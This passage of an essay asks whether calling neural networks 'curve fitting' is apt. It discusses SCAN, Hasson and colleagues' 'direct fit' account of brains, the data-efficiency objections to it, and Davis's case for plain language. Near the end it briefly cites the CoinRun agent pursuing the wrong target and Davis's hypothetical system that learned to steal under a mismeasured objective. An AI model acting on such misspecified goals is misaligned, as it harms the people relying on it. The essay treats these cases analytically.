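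A test called SCAN measures this ability. The network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including combinations that the researchers left out of the training data. The first networks did badly on these, but later ones scored well or even perfectly after researchers changed the design or the training data. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of small artificial tasks, and its accuracy and mistakes on new combinations resembled people's. These artificial tests don't show that large language models always recombine words correctly, but all the networks, whether they failed or succeeded, were fitted functions.

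### Whether brains are fitted too

The comparison with firing neurons shows that the argument is invalid, but it gives no reason to believe that a network can think. People knew that humans think long before they knew about neurons, whereas they disagree about whether networks can think.

The two descriptions are also about different things. "Fires neurons" describes what a brain does from moment to moment, as "multiplies and adds numbers" would for a network. "Curve fitting" describes how a network got its parameters, so a closer comparison would be with how a brain gets its connections. It is also more useful to know than "multiplies and adds numbers", because it suggests which inputs the network was trained on.

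Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains, like artificial neural networks, adjust enormous numbers of connections to match examples without working out the rules behind them. A cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 50,000 neurons, each with perhaps 6,000 adjustable connections, which makes about 300 million parameters. They compare this "direct fit" to evolution, which produced eyes and wings without a theory of optics or flight.

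Hasson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of about 180,000 weights, trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the formula for the wave did, but failed outside it. They then imagined a world where the wave exists only in the middle and an irregular curve continues on both sides. After training on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, the same network predicted new points well across the whole range, while the sine formula was wrong everywhere except the middle. They conclude that a learner with enough varied examples seldom has to extrapolate, and that much of the real world has no simple formula to find.

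Their main example is face recognition. Google's FaceNet learned from 200 million photographs of eight million people, and it recognises people who were not among them. A typical person knows about 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would perform more like a person if trained on only that many. They also predict that a network trained only on Western faces would do worse on East Asian ones, as people with similar experience do. In their view, networks only interpolate, and people do the same much of the time.

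Hasson and colleagues list five conditions for direct fit to work. The world must have a stable structure, and the examples must cover it densely and widely. The network needs enough dimensions to represent it, a suitable objective, and some safeguard against overfitting. Dense coverage is harder to achieve than the sine wave example suggests. FaceNet reduces each photograph to 128 numbers. Halving each number's range divides the space into about 3 × 10³⁸ cells, so even 200 million photographs leave almost all of them empty. FaceNet must therefore benefit from the orderly way in which real faces vary, or from its own inductive bias, and the word "interpolation" leaves out most of that explanation.

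Another difficulty is that people need so little data. GPT-2, which Hasson and colleagues use as their example of a language model, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or about seven billion words. A child who heard five million words a year would need more than a thousand years to hear that many. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, accepts that interpolation can work well with big data, but warns that it may need a prohibitive amount and that it provides no theoretical insight. He adds that the genome encodes the brain's architecture, so a child doesn't start from nothing. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023) also suggests that evolution may have given people biases, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, that let them learn from fewer examples. Its youngest participants were four, so the study could not distinguish inherited biases from those learned in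 infancy.

Hasson and colleagues accept that the genome may constrain learning very strongly, and they regard evolution as a much longer fitting process. This reply is reasonable, but it stretches the label "curve fitting". If natural selection counts as curve fitting, then every living thing is a product of it, and we can't infer from the label what any of them can do.

People also extrapolate. Someone who saw the sine wave between −5 and 5 would probably continue it in both directions. Segert and Cohen (2023) wrote in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* that it was unclear whether a transformer alone could reproduce people's ability to extrapolate simple functions. Adding two inductive biases taken from models of abstract reasoning helped. Hasson and colleagues concede that people can discover laws of nature and deal with completely new kinds of situations. They think these abilities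 must arise from direct fit, since the brain has nothing else to build them from, but they don't know how.

They also argue that any simple rule a network seems to have learned is an accidental reflection of its training data, and that the network doesn't use it to extrapolate. Later experiments are evidence against this as a general claim. When researchers disrupted the circular method in the modular addition network, its answers changed, so the network did depend on that rule to get unseen pairs right.

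Comparisons between brains and networks give mixed results. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) reported simulations suggesting that direct fitting is a workable way to learn to see. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2025) found that people who began with repetitive examples never quite mastered a task, while those who began with varied ones kept a flexible strategy even when later examples were repetitive. Transformers also have difficulty becoming flexible after memorizing answers, but they are more likely than people to lose their flexibility as training continues.

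Hasson and colleagues themselves point out that most artificial networks have no body and can't act on what they see. This may matter even for simple shapes. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks didn't fully explain people's behaviour, possibly because people can also draw shapes, while the networks only processed pictures.

### What the label is good for

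Freeborn describes the choice between these ways of talking using the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the scientific image, which is the world as science describes it, and the manifest image, which is the world as it appears to us in ordinary life. A deep learning system is an elaborate curve fitter in the scientific image, but in the manifest image it appears to be an agent with some capacity for understanding. Freeborn also observes that these systems succeed very unevenly, and that people react in contradictory ways. When a system succeeds, they ask how it could have done so without understanding, and when it fails, they ask how it could have understood anything. He thinks fractured understanding accounts for both.

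Both images can be useful for the same system. Someone supervising a software agent through a long task will predict its next step better from its goal and the latest error message than from its parameters. But someone puzzled by ChatGPT's early mistake about the steel and the feathers should look at its training text.

The best case for the label is that it encourages people to look at the training data. An engineer who thought of the CoinRun agent as a function fitted to examples might have noticed that the coin was always in the same place. Davis repeats a saying among engineers that if a network surprises you, you haven't looked closely enough at its training data. The label also gives people a reason not to assume that a good score will hold under new conditions. If a hospital buys a network that reads X-rays well elsewhere, its doctors should ask whether the training images came from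 similar machines and patients.

Another reason Davis prefers dull language is that words like "training" and "reward" suggest an animal that might turn on its owner. In a later comment on his essay, he complained that many people who worry about AI imagine engineers summoning a little animal, when the textbooks describe methods for fitting statistical models. People who expect a creature may look for secret motives when the designers measured the wrong thing, as in his hypothetical example of a system that learned to steal.

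Davis goes too far, though, when he writes that "the model is the dataset". Zhang and colleagues trained two image networks on the same photographs. Both learned them perfectly, but one was far better with new pictures, a gap nobody could have predicted from the photographs alone.
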